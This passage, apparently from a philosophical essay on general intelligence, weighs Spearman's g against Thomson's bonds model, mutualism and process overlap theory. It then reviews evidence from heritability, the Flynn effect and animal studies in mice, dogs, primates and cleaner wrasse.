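Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, argues that this model already contains a general factor. Any bond can help with any test, so each bond is a small piece of general ability, and √(pq) is just Spearman's product gᵢ × gⱼ, with √p as gᵢ and √q as gⱼ. The algebra is right, and the average quality of a person's bonds plays the same role in Thomson's model as g does in Spearman's. But the two models still imply different effects when something in the mind changes. Altering a single common cause would change every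 score, whereas altering one bond among thousands would slightly change only the scores on tests that used it. The objection is also weaker against the 1916 design, in which no die could affect more than half of the tests.

Thomson's model has more trouble explaining other facts. Complex tests ought to be the best measures of g, since they presumably use the most bonds, but some very narrow tests also measure it well. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards seem to need much the same bonds, yet they correlate only modestly. Searching a display and searching one's memory seem quite different, yet they correlate highly. Thomson could have answered that we are poor judges of which bonds a test uses, but he never specified what the bonds were, so that answer would be almost impossible to check. His model also didn't explain why tests form the groups that CHC theory describes.

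Thomson's bonds model lost ground to Spearman's for decades, until Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived it in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009).

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they called mutualism. Abilities may start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others develop. For instance, a good short-term memory helps a child find better strategies, and better strategies help the child use memory better. Language and reasoning may support each other in a similar way.

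The mathematics comes from ecology, where biologists use it for species that benefit one another. Let xᵢ be a person's level on ability i. It grows according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term describes growth that is fast to begin with and levels off at a limit, Kᵢ, which might depend on the size or speed of the relevant part of the brain. The constant aᵢ sets the pace. The second term adds the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. People differ in their limits, but M is the same for everyone.

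Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. For an ability above zero, this happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, or, for all the abilities together, x = (I − M)⁻¹K.

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. The starting levels and growth rates have dropped out.

Take the simplest case, with two abilities that support each other with strength m. Solving the two equations gives

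x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²) and x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁)/(1 − m²).

Each ability now depends on both limits. If the limits are independent and vary equally from person to person, the abilities correlate

r = 2m/(1 + m²),

which is 0.5 when m is about 0.27. So fairly weak support is enough to produce a typical correlation between mental tests, even though nothing in the model causes both abilities.

With more abilities, the support can be weaker still. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, independent limits and a strength of 0.05 for every link. The abilities correlated at close to 0.5, and a model with one general factor fitted the results well. Each ability receives support from fifteen others, so one with an average limit of 3 reaches about 12. If every link were stronger than 1/15, the abilities would grow without end, which doesn't happen in people, so the model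 works only when the links are weak enough.

The links don't have to be equal, or even all positive. In one set of simulations, about a fifth of them were negative, as when two skills compete for practice time, and the positive manifold still appeared. In another, the researchers divided the sixteen abilities into four groups, with links of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. This produced four group factors with a general factor above them, much like the hierarchy in CHC theory. Thomson's original model didn't explain that structure.

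### Process overlap

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway returned to Thomson's idea of shared elements and tried to identify them. According to their process overlap theory, answering an item on an intelligence test requires some processes specific to a domain, such as handling words or imagining shapes, and some executive processes that serve many domains, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. No single process is involved in every item.

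To see how this can produce a general factor, suppose there are three independent executive processes, A, B and C. A verbal test uses A and B, a number test uses B and C, and a spatial test uses C and A. If scores are simple sums, Thomson's formula gives a correlation of 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5 for each pair of tests, even though no process is common to all three. Tests within a domain also share domain-specific processes, so they correlate more strongly with one another. Burgoyne (2022) uses this to explain why similar tests form clusters.

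In the full theory, scores are not simple sums. Conway and colleagues give the probability that a person answers an item correctly as

P = Π_d [e^(S_d)/(1 + e^(S_d))],

where the product runs over the domains d that the item involves, executive processes being one of them. S_d adds up, for the processes the item uses in that domain, how far the person's ability exceeds the difficulty of the item, multiplied by how sharply the item separates strong people from weak ones. Within a domain, a strong process can make up for a weak one. Across domains it cannot, because the person has to get past every domain to solve the item.

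A person with a 0.9 chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle but only a 0.5 chance of managing the executive part would solve the puzzle with probability 0.45. Perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 0.5, but raising the executive part to 0.9 would bring it to 0.81. Weak executive processes therefore lower people's scores on many kinds of test at once. This would explain why working memory, which relies heavily on those processes, correlates so strongly with g.

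The theory's weak point is that nobody has settled what the executive processes are. Conway and colleagues admit that the original theory treated them as a black box. When they reanalysed three datasets, of 243, 234 and 945 people, the results did not match their simulation of the theory. They attribute the mismatch largely to problems with the earlier studies' methods. They may be right, but the central part of the theory still lacks firm support. If the executive processes turned out to be correlated across people, the theory would also be hard to distinguish from one that posits a common cause.

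### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Test scores from a single occasion are unlikely to show which explanation is correct. Van der Maas and colleagues note that some versions of their model imply exactly the same correlations as a factor model, and *Measuring mental capacity* reports that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain. A set of statistical notes, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, suggests a possible way to tell these two apart. In a factor model with fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores all lie on a flat surface, whereas Thomson's model allows them to lie anywhere if it has more abilities than tests. But actual scores include errors, which scatter people off the surface under either model.

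Following people over time is a better approach. If g drives every ability, a person's vocabulary should have no effect of its own on how fast their reasoning improves. Cattell proposed that people use their fluid ability to acquire knowledge, so reasoning should predict later gains in vocabulary but not the reverse. Mutualism implies that each should predict later gains in the other.

Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, compared these predictions. They tested 785 people aged 14 to 24 on vocabulary and on puzzles about completing patterns, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. They then modelled the change in each ability as

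change in reasoning = β × initial reasoning + γ × initial vocabulary,

with a matching equation for vocabulary. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted almost perfectly, with a chi-squared value, a measure of misfit, of 0.13, against 26.3 for the investment model and 30.1 for the g model. Even after a penalty for its extra complexity, it came out as by far the likeliest of the three.

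The method behind this seemingly strong evidence has a flaw. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate in latent change* describes simulations in which the same method found an effect of one ability on another when neither had really changed. Suppose two people get the same reasoning score, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Vocabulary and reasoning usually go together, so the person with the larger vocabulary probably had a bad day and reasons better than the score suggests. That person's reasoning score will tend to rise on a second test, which makes it look as though the vocabulary helped. A common cause combined with imperfect tests could therefore produce the pattern that Kievit and colleagues took as a sign of mutualism. In the simulations, more reliable tests did not necessarily remove the problem.

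Other studies that follow people over time have not settled the matter. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* reviews a German study of 3,880 pupils aged 11 to 14. Their mathematics achievement predicted gains in fluid reasoning over all three periods examined, but fluid reasoning predicted gains in mathematics over only one. This is nearly the opposite of what Cattell's idea implies. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that fluid reasoning and the ability to learn associations strengthen each other. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* reports simulated reanalyses of that study and finds its evidence inconclusive. *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* criticizes many studies of ability and school achievement for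 relying on only two rounds of testing or on small, selective samples.

Mutualism also predicts that correlations between abilities will grow stronger during childhood, as initially unrelated abilities become linked. Kievit and colleagues acknowledge evidence against this. One line of research found that the structure of g was fairly stable between ages two and a half and ten, and a study comparing people of different ages did not clearly find the expected increase. These results count against the strongest version of the theory, though the links could form before children are old enough for such tests.

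Results from infants fit mutualism better. In 1949, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's test scores in their first three years and their scores at 18. The mutualism model produces the same pattern, because the starting levels of abilities don't affect their final levels and the limits on growth show their effects only gradually. But tests for babies measure rather different things from tests for adults, so Bayley's result is also consistent with a common cause.

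Experiments would be more convincing than any of these studies, because researchers could choose who is trained in a single ability and then test whether those people's other abilities also improve. The best-known attempts are trials of working-memory training. Participants generally get better at the tasks they practise and at similar ones, but trials that give the comparison group another demanding activity have mostly found little or no gain in reasoning.

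This is some evidence against process overlap theory, unless the participants only learned tricks for the practised tasks and their executive processes did not change. It is weaker evidence against mutualism than it seems. In the simulation with sixteen abilities, raising one ability by a point eventually raises each of the others by only a sixth of a point. A trial lasting a few weeks could easily miss an effect that small, and many of the trials involved adults, whose abilities had largely finished developing. The finding is also compatible with a common cause, since training may improve a specific skill without changing g.

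Brain injuries sometimes destroy one ability and leave others almost intact. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of g, cited this as evidence against Thomson's theory. If the bonds for every test are scattered through the brain at random, an injury that destroys 5% of them should remove about 5% of the bonds behind every test, and nobody should lose only speech. The argument works against randomly scattered bonds, but it fails if the bonds used for speech lie close together, since one stroke could then destroy many of them at once.

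Such injuries also don't show that g is a single thing. A common cause could remain intact when a person loses a specific ability. Better evidence for a common cause would be an injury that lowered every score in proportion to its loading on g, and that neurologists could trace to a single damaged process.

The explanations can also be true together. In the model with two abilities, suppose the limits on the abilities correlate 0.3, perhaps because some people have generally healthier brains. Mutual support of 0.12 then raises the correlation between the abilities to 0.5. Part of the positive manifold would come from a common cause and part from development, and researchers would have to estimate how much each contributes.

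### Why g does not describe a single mind

All these explanations are about why some people do better than others. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes a long-standing division in psychology between the study of how minds work in general and the study of how people differ. The general factor belongs to the second, because psychologists calculate it from variation in test scores. Anything that everyone has to the same degree therefore doesn't affect it. For example, people need to understand the instructions to do well on an intelligence test, but in a group whose members all understand them equally well, that understanding contributes nothing to the general factor.

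The hundred exact copies of one versatile person, mentioned earlier, are the extreme case. Their scores differ only by luck, and luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another. With five tests, their first component would therefore account for only 20% of the variance, the same as for five unrelated tests.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever a group's members are unusually alike. In the earlier example of five tests that correlate 0.5, suppose half the variance in each test comes from g and half from something specific to the test. If only students at a selective university took the tests, and the variance of g among them were half as large, the correlations would fall to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or about 0.33, and the first component's share of the variance would fall from 60% to 47%. No one's mind would have changed, but g would explain less of the difference between the students'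 scores because they differ less in g.

A pattern across people may not hold within one person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who tries to go faster than usual will make more. Similarly, the correlation between vocabulary and reasoning does not show that someone who learns a thousand new words will reason better. Researchers need experiments and repeated tests of the same people to find out.

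Two people with the same g may also have quite different minds. In the simulations by van der Maas and colleagues, one person could score highly on most tests because of an exceptionally high limit on memory, and another because of an exceptionally high limit on language. A third might have no outstanding strengths, but also no low limits that hold the other abilities back.

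## Whether human general intelligence is a kind

Defenders of the common-cause reading of g do not rely only on correlations between tests. Jensen (1998), in *The g Factor*, devotes whole chapters to its biology, its heritability and its practical value. The realist argument that draws on such findings has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People keep much the same standing on g throughout their lives.
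2. Genetic differences account for much of the variation in g.
3. Largely the same genes affect very different mental abilities.
4. g predicts how well people do at school and at work, and how healthy they are.
5. So g is probably a real property of people's brains, since that would best explain the rest.

*Genetics and intelligence differences* (Plomin and Deary, 2014) supports all four premises. In one study, people took a test at age 11 and again at 79, and their scores correlated 0.63. Twin studies put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy, 40% in adolescence and 60% in adulthood. Scores on different mental tests correlate about 0.3 on average, but the genetic influences on them correlate 0.6 or more. Roughly speaking, a gene linked to one ability has a better than even chance of being linked to another. Among more than 5,000 pairs of 12-year-old twins, the genetic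 influences on intelligence correlated 0.88 with those on reading and 0.86 with those on mathematics.

Plomin and Deary accept, however, that these shared genes are consistent with several accounts of how the brain produces abilities. The premises are fairly well supported, and the dispute is mostly about whether the conclusion follows from them.

### What heritability shows

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population and its actual surroundings, that comes from genetic differences. In the simplest case,

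h² = V_G/(V_G + V_E),

where V_G is the variance due to genes and V_E the variance due to everything else. IQ scores have a variance of 225. If genes contribute 135 of that and surroundings 90, heritability is 60%. If children's schools and diets then became more alike, so that V_E fell to 45, heritability would rise to 135/180, or 75%, without any change in anyone's genes.

A heritable trait may also depend heavily on environment. Plomin and Deary think the heritability of intelligence rises with age because children increasingly choose environments that suit them, which magnifies small genetic differences. A child who finds reading slightly easier may read far more books, and the effect of those books will appear as genetic in a twin study.

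Serpico gives an example in which genes matter a great deal and heritability is zero. Genes build arms, but if every one-armed person in a population lost the other arm in a war, genetic differences explain none of the variation in the number of arms. The philosopher Ned Block gave the opposite kind of example. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because a difference in chromosomes separated the wearers from everyone else, but nobody would have looked for an earring-wearing property in the brain.

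Genetic differences affect intelligence test scores by some route. A method that compares the DNA of unrelated people gave a heritability of 0.35 in a sample where the twin method gave 0.47. Some critics conclude that heritability is no evidence of genetic influence, which goes too far for intelligence. But this doesn't help the realist much, because a mere index can be heritable too. If someone adds up ten unrelated abilities, each with the same variance and each 60% heritable, the total is also 60% heritable, even though it corresponds to no single property of anyone.

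The shared genes are better evidence for realism, since unrelated abilities would not have them. But abilities that help one another grow could also come to share genetic influences. Suppose that, in the model with two abilities and mutual support of 0.27, a separate set of genes sets the limit on each ability. Each ability ends up depending on both limits, and so on both sets of genes, and the genetic correlation between the abilities is 0.5. The real correlations are often higher, which may mean that some genes affect many abilities directly.

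Researchers who search the genome for those genes have found very many, each with a tiny effect. The largest study of intelligence that Plomin and Deary could report in 2014 covered nearly 18,000 children and found no variant that met the usual standard of significance. The largest effects each accounted for 0.2% of the variance, which for a very common variant is about one IQ point per copy. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues combined data on about 270,000 people and linked 205 regions of the genome to intelligence, but a score that added up variants from across the genome predicted only about 5% of the variation in new samples. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reviews a decade of this work.

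These results make a genetic essence of intelligence very unlikely. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that Serpico discusses, shows what such an essence might look like. People with the disorder cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in many foods, and without a special diet it builds up and harms the developing brain. Their low scores share this cause, but most low scores have other causes, which can include a difficult birth, poor nutrition or a head injury.

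The same results are still consistent with the common-cause reading. Thousands of genetic variants each affect height very slightly, yet height is a real property that can be measured directly with a tape measure. Many genes could likewise influence a single property of the brain. But nobody has found a way to identify g without starting from test scores.

### Serpico's case against a kind

Serpico argues that the standard model of intelligence, as one general and highly heritable ability, relies on essentialism in two ways. Researchers who attribute 80% of intelligence to genes and 20% to environment treat the two as separate forces, as though everyone had an inner nature that would develop regardless of environment. Those who search for individual genes behind g seem to hope for something more like the atomic number that defines gold. The criticism fits Jensen, who wrote in 1969 that IQ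 tests reflect "innate, genetically determined aspects of intellectual ability". It fits Plomin and Deary less well, since they treat it as a law that no trait is wholly heritable, and they expect intelligence to be influenced by many genes with small effects.

Serpico then tries a cluster model. People can arrive at the same IQ with different strengths and for different reasons, so no single ability or cause is necessary for a given IQ. Boyd's theory can accommodate this. The cluster would consist of people's performances on various tests, the mental processes behind them and perhaps some genes, and g would be the mechanism that holds the cluster together. High and low scorers would belong to the same kind but differ in how well g works.

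This view improves on essentialism, but it requires g to be a mechanism, which correlations among test scores can't establish. If psychologists know about g only because test scores correlate, they can't cite g to explain the correlations. They need independent evidence from studies of the brain or mental processes.

The candidates so far have been disappointing. Jensen came to identify intelligence with the frequency of the brain's electrical oscillations, but *g as bridge model* (Curry, 2021) reports that brain imaging has not supported this. The neuroscientists Rex Jung and Richard Haier traced performance on IQ tests to a network of parietal and frontal regions that works more efficiently in some people than in others, but they did not identify what makes it efficient. Working memory correlates between 0.6 and 0.8 with the factor behind tests of fluid reasoning, but only between 0.3 and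 0.6 with g as a whole, which leaves at least 64% of the variance in g unexplained.

Serpico concludes that researchers don't need to treat intelligence as a kind and would learn more by studying particular processes. Similarly, a biologist who wants to know why some animals escape predators would do better to look for genes that affect the traits behind speed than for genes for escaping.

Serpico's advice is sensible, but the argument concludes too quickly that there is no kind because there is no single mechanism. Boyd never required a cluster to have a single mechanism. If abilities support one another as they develop, that support could hold the cluster together, and human general intelligence would then be a cluster kind in which g causes nothing. The evidence for mutual support is inconclusive, but Serpico's argument does not rule out this possibility.

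### Intelligence as an index, like health

Some psychologists have accepted that g is not a cause and asked what IQ scores would then mean. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, compare intelligence with health. A doctor could combine a patient's blood pressure, lung capacity and eyesight into a health index that might predict quite well how long the patient will live. But the index does not cause the lungs to work, and health has no location in the body. They argue that g has the same status if mutualism or Thomson's theory is right. Components such as working memory may still have a definite basis in the brain, just as lung capacity has one in the lungs.

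The difference affects how psychologists should choose their tests. Accurate thermometers are interchangeable, but replacing eyesight with hearing in a health index produces a different index, even if the two rank patients in much the same order. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom therefore think that no set of tests is uniquely right, and that psychologists should choose mainly by what the total predicts. They even allow that an index might include the number of books a person owns. This is why their title, "Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously", revives a definition from 1923 that psychology students learn to dismiss as silly.

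They also expected the search for a gene for g to be fruitless. If they meant that no variant would be associated with g, they were wrong, because the later studies found some. Those findings are still compatible with the comparison with health, since a variant that improves people's lungs will be associated with any health index that includes lung capacity. The comparison also allows for a partial common cause, since ageing damages most organs at once.

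### Intelligence as an everyday idea

Anyone building an index of intelligence has to decide which abilities to include, and people disagree about which ones count. Pavese observes in *Intelligence Socialism* that people readily infer that a "math genius" is a genius but hesitate to infer the same of a "soccer genius". The best-known intelligence tests likewise leave out bodily skill.

*Street Smarts* (Curry 2021) describes a sharper disagreement. In the Kenyan village of Usenge, where more than 95% of children have illnesses caused by parasites, the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested children's knowledge of herbal remedies. This knowledge was unrelated to the children's scores on abstract reasoning and correlated negatively with their vocabulary in English, which they learn at school. Many families there do not particularly value formal schooling, and the children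 they consider clever may leave school early for an apprenticeship.

A realist can answer that the result reflects how the children spend their time, since time with a healer leaves less for English lessons. That may well be true, but then the positive manifold depends partly on which skills a society teaches together, and test-makers could eliminate it by choosing skills that compete for children's time.

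Curry holds that being intelligent, in the everyday sense, means being better than others at solving the intellectual problems that the person judging thinks worth solving. An American teacher and a Kenyan uncle can judge the same child differently without either being wrong. Whether the child can treat a fever with herbs is a matter of fact, but whether that skill counts towards intelligence depends on who is judging. This account makes the category of intelligence conventional, though not the abilities in it.

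Curry argues in *g as bridge model* that g is a good model of the relation between everyday intelligence and the brain, because it isolates the features of people's thinking that certain societies value. Curry considers it a poor model of either one alone, since it leaves out any part of everyday intelligence that the tests leave out and ignores how the brain's underlying processes work. This account would explain why g predicts success in those societies better than a direct measure of one mental process does. But a plain index of many useful abilities would also predict success better than such a measure, so g's advantage is not evidence for Curry's account in particular.

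### The long rise in test scores

Average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. They have recently begun to fall in some European countries. At three points a decade, an average person from 1930 would score about 85 by the standards of 1980, yet few people think their grandparents' generation had that much more trouble understanding the world.

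Genes could hardly have changed so fast. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg also found the rise and the later fall among brothers in Norwegian families, so a shift in the mix of families having children cannot explain either trend. These findings are compatible with high heritability. If better surroundings add ten points to everyone's score, the average rises by ten, but the variance, and therefore the heritability, stays the same. The effect does show that a highly heritable trait need not be hard to change.

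The rise in IQ scores is awkward for anyone who thinks that IQ tests measure g as thermometers measure temperature. Either people's g rose enormously, or the same score now indicates a different amount of it. Realists often choose the second answer and point out that the gains were uneven, with large rises on pattern-completion puzzles and small ones on vocabulary and arithmetic. But psychologists regard those puzzles as among the best measures of g. If scores on them can rise so much in fifty years without a matching rise in g, we can use a score only to compare someone's g with that of people who grew up in similar conditions.

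The cluster account can fit uneven gains if the links between abilities are weak, as they are in the mutualism model. The index account fits them most easily, since any component of an index can rise by itself. But this supports the index account only modestly, because an index would also have been compatible with even gains or none. Flynn explained the gains by arguing that industrial societies changed which problems people habitually deal with and think worth solving. Curry welcomes this explanation and suggests that earlier generations trained their minds for different problems.

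### What prediction can settle

The realist's premise about prediction matters more in practice than the others. Curry reports that, among psychological traits, only conscientiousness rivals g as a predictor of educational attainment, job complexity and socioeconomic status. This makes g projectible, at least in the societies where psychologists have mostly studied it.

Serpico (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence*, notes that many critics consider the predictive success of IQ tests circular, since psychologists designed the tests to predict success at school. The first widely used test, by Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon, was meant to identify children who needed special teaching. Block and Gerald Dworkin had argued in 1974 that g is not a reliable measure of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Drawing on them, Curry suggests that even tests of abstract reasoning may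 reward ambition, patience and familiarity with tests, which would also help people at school and at work. The circularity objection is weaker for the finding that high scorers live longer, because nobody chose the questions to predict lifespan, although education and income may explain some of the link.

Even if g's predictive power doesn't come from how the tests were designed, it doesn't require a common cause. Suppose success in a job is the sum of five unrelated abilities, each with a variance of 1, and luck, with a variance of 15. The total of the abilities then has a variance of 5 and correlates √(5/20), or 0.5, with success. An employer could use that total to predict success for years, even though it is only a sum of unrelated abilities.

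The accounts still make different predictions about unfamiliar cases. If general intelligence is an index, it should predict less well when a task needs an unusual mix of abilities, or when one ability has changed while the others have not. In Usenge, for example, an employer who hired herbalists by their English vocabulary would have tended to reject the best ones.

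## General intelligence in other animals

Experimenters can raise mice in identical cages, train some of them on a single skill and give others drugs, which makes it easier to find out why their test scores correlate. Animal species also differ from one another far more than people do, so studying them can show whether abilities that correlate in humans also correlate in minds that evolved separately.

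Claims about animal intelligence can address whether individuals of a species that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, or whether we can rank whole species on a single scale. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) uses g for a general factor among the members of one species and G for one among species.

G and g can each exist without the other. If chimpanzees beat lemurs at every task, but individuals within each species were equally able, there would be a G but no g. If two species had the same average on every task, but each had some individuals that were good at everything, there would be a g but no G.

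### Mice, dogs and chimpanzees

The best evidence about individual animals comes from mice. The psychologist Louis Matzel and his colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, including finding a way through a maze, telling smells apart and learning to fear a signal. They chose a genetically mixed strain so that the mice would differ as much as possible. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* reports that the mice's scores correlated positively across all the tasks, and that a single factor explained 38% of the differences in their performance.

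A single factor that explains 38% of the variance across five tasks is weaker evidence of general intelligence than its closeness to the human figure of 40–60% suggests. The factor would explain 20% even if the tasks were unrelated, and if all five correlated equally, 38% would require a correlation of only about 0.22. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) pooled 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which Poirier and colleagues consider fairly weak support for general intelligence. At that average, two tasks share only about 3% of their variance.

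Measurement error may explain some of this weakness. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species and found average repeatabilities of only 0.15 to 0.28, where 1 would mean that the differences between individuals stayed the same every time. If two tasks each had a repeatability of 0.28, Spearman's correction for measurement error would raise an average correlation of 0.185 to 0.66. That figure is only illustrative, because the two averages come from different collections of studies, but the calculation shows that low correlations in animals are poor evidence against a general factor.

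The mouse experiments also provide evidence about causes. In one experiment with 29 mice, working memory training improved general performance on the five tasks, a wider benefit than it usually has in people. This was largely because it improved selective attention, the ability to ignore distractions. In another, drugs that reduce anxiety made mice explore more but didn't improve their scores, so the general factor is probably not just boldness. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* links the scores of 60 mice to the activity of genes involved in dopamine signalling. These studies are small, but together they suggest that something real connects the abilities. It could be one shared process, such as attention, rather than a property that drives everything a mouse can do.

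A narrower explanation is that all five tasks involve learning. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, points out that tasks that use the same mechanism, such as learning by association, could correlate without any truly general ability. Matzel's team called their factor "general learning ability", a more cautious name than "intelligence".

The pattern may also depend on the laboratory. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports no significant correlations between tasks among wild mice. Burkart and colleagues suggest that a general factor might not appear in such animals because individuals with different experiences practise different skills. Practised skills become automatic, so an animal's scores may reflect its history more than its general ability. This is plausible, but if researchers explain away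 every missing correlation this way, g becomes hard to refute. They can partly avoid the problem by testing animals with similar upbringings and leaving out skills, such as tool use, that depend heavily on practice.

Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams tested 68 border collies on six tasks and found a general factor that explained 17% of the variation. Four of the tasks required finding a way round a barrier, and the other two required following a person's pointing and telling quantities apart. Skill at detours may therefore account for part of the factor. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes a common factor in another group of dogs, but treats it as only a statistical construct until researchers validate it against something outside the tests.

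Two studies seem to disagree about whether chimpanzees have a general factor of intelligence. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children 15 tasks about objects and other individuals. They found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, but no general factor in either. William Hopkins and his colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from much the same battery and found a general factor. They estimated its heritability at about 53%, and the results held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

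The studies used different statistics. Herrmann's team sorted the tasks into domains beforehand and checked how well the scores fitted those domains, while Hopkins's team derived the factors from the correlations. Hopkins's team then rotated their factors, redividing the shared variance so that each task belonged mainly to one factor, and the general factor seemed to disappear. Rotation tends to have that effect even when a general factor exists. Herrmann's analysis also found no general factor in human children, so its failure to find one in chimpanzees doesn't show much about how they differ from us.

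### Ranking species

*Fishy Cooperation* (de Waal, 2006) describes a common belief that animals can be ranked by intelligence, with humans at the top, other primates just below and fish near the bottom. There is fairly strong evidence for something like this among primates. Robert Deaner and his colleagues combined results for 24 species and genera on nine kinds of laboratory test, including tool use and reversal learning, in which an animal has to switch when a choice that used to earn food stops doing so. A single scale correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and the great apes ranked highest.

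Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland used published observations instead of tests. For 62 primate species, they collected reports of animals inventing new behaviour, using tools, learning from others, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance, and it correlated with both brain size and Deaner's scale. With five measures, 65% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between them, three times the average that Poirier and colleagues found.

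Stronger correlations between species than within them don't show that general intelligence matters more between species. Averaging scores across a species smooths out individual animals' bad days, which raises correlations. A sample that runs from lemurs to gorillas also varies much more than a group of laboratory mice, and wider variation raises correlations, as it does among human test-takers.

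Evan MacLean and his colleagues used two tasks to test self-control in 36 species, not all of them primates. In one, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. In the other, it had to stop searching a familiar hiding place after watching someone move the food elsewhere. Among primates, species with larger brains did better. Burkart and colleagues found that the self-control scores shared 66% of their variance with Deaner's scale, though that analysis seems to have included only 11 species.

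Shared ancestry complicates all such comparisons because related species aren't independent cases. Suppose the ancestor of the great apes became good at both tool use and reversal learning, for unrelated reasons. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans might all inherit both skills, and one coincidence would look like four separate cases. Burkart and colleagues accounted for shared ancestry in their self-control analysis, and the correlation remained. Studies within one species avoid the problem. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) found a general factor in cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, although the study had only 22 animals.

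No statistical method can correct for a test that suits one species better than another. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus et al., 2020) describes experiments in which chimpanzees begged people for food and showed little sign of knowing what those people could see. When chimpanzees competed with one another for food, they took account of what their rivals could see. Most tests of dogs rely on sight or hearing, although smell is their most important sense. Motivation also affects results. Among marmosets and their relatives, females seemed better at solving problems than males until researchers allowed for how much attention the males were paying.

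Studies that give several species the same tasks have found less support for a general factor. *A Modular Mind?* examined individual scores from seven primate species and found no general factor within or between them. Burkart and colleagues suggest this is because individual scores are noisy and the species were too similar for a general factor to show up between them.

### Is there one cognition?

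Burkart and colleagues also argue that if natural selection had given each species its own set of specialised skills, there would be little reason for the same species to do well across very different tests. Nor would G need to rise with brain size, because even a complex specialised skill can need very little brain tissue. They conclude that vertebrate minds combine specialised skills with a general ability. But they admit that researchers have studied what g measures much less in primates than in mice, and that the primate studies had not properly ruled out differences in motivation or anxiety.

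Bräuer and colleagues reply that there is "not 'one cognition'", because skills evolve separately in response to particular needs. Dogs are better than any other species at communicating with people but unremarkable at solving physical problems. Wolves beat them at using causal clues to find hidden food and tend to cooperate better with their own kind. New Caledonian crows make sophisticated tools, yet have done no better than other members of the crow family at dropping stones into water to raise a floating reward. They also don't seem especially good at learning from one another. Orangutans, which live mostly alone, have beaten the more sociable chimpanzees at resisting an impulse.

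These cases don't refute G, because a factor that accounts for 65% of the variance allows for many exceptions, and a few well-known species can't show how common those exceptions are. Bräuer and colleagues accept that abilities may cluster in other animals, and deny only that they must always cluster as they do in humans. Burkart and colleagues could agree with most of this.

A more serious problem for G is that people choose the tests. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, can remember more than 100 places where it stored food several months earlier, which is far beyond most people. If test batteries included more tasks of this kind, the ranking of species might look quite different. But Deaner's laboratory tests and Reader's field observations put primates in a similar order, as we would expect if both measured a natural quantity. That agreement is good evidence for a G among primates,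 though much weaker evidence for a scale that also includes birds and fish.

### The cleaner fish and the two plates

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, called its clients. Some clients are residents that live nearby and have no other cleaner to go to, while others are visitors that may leave if they have to wait. When one of each arrives, a cleaner that serves the visitor first can usually eat from both. Cleaners have over 2,000 encounters with clients a day.

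Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, turned this choice into a laboratory task. The experimenter offered an animal the same food on two plates that looked different. If the animal ate from the "permanent" plate first, the experimenter took the "ephemeral" plate away. If it ate from the ephemeral plate first, the permanent one stayed and it could eat from both. This is hard because the first mouthful is the same either way, so the animal has to connect its choice with a second mouthful that comes later.

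All six adult cleaner fish learned to start with the ephemeral plate, typically after about 45 trials. Within the limit of 100 trials, two of the four chimpanzees learned it too, but none of the four orangutans or eight capuchin monkeys did. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the plates, all six fish learned the new rule, but neither of the successful chimpanzees did.

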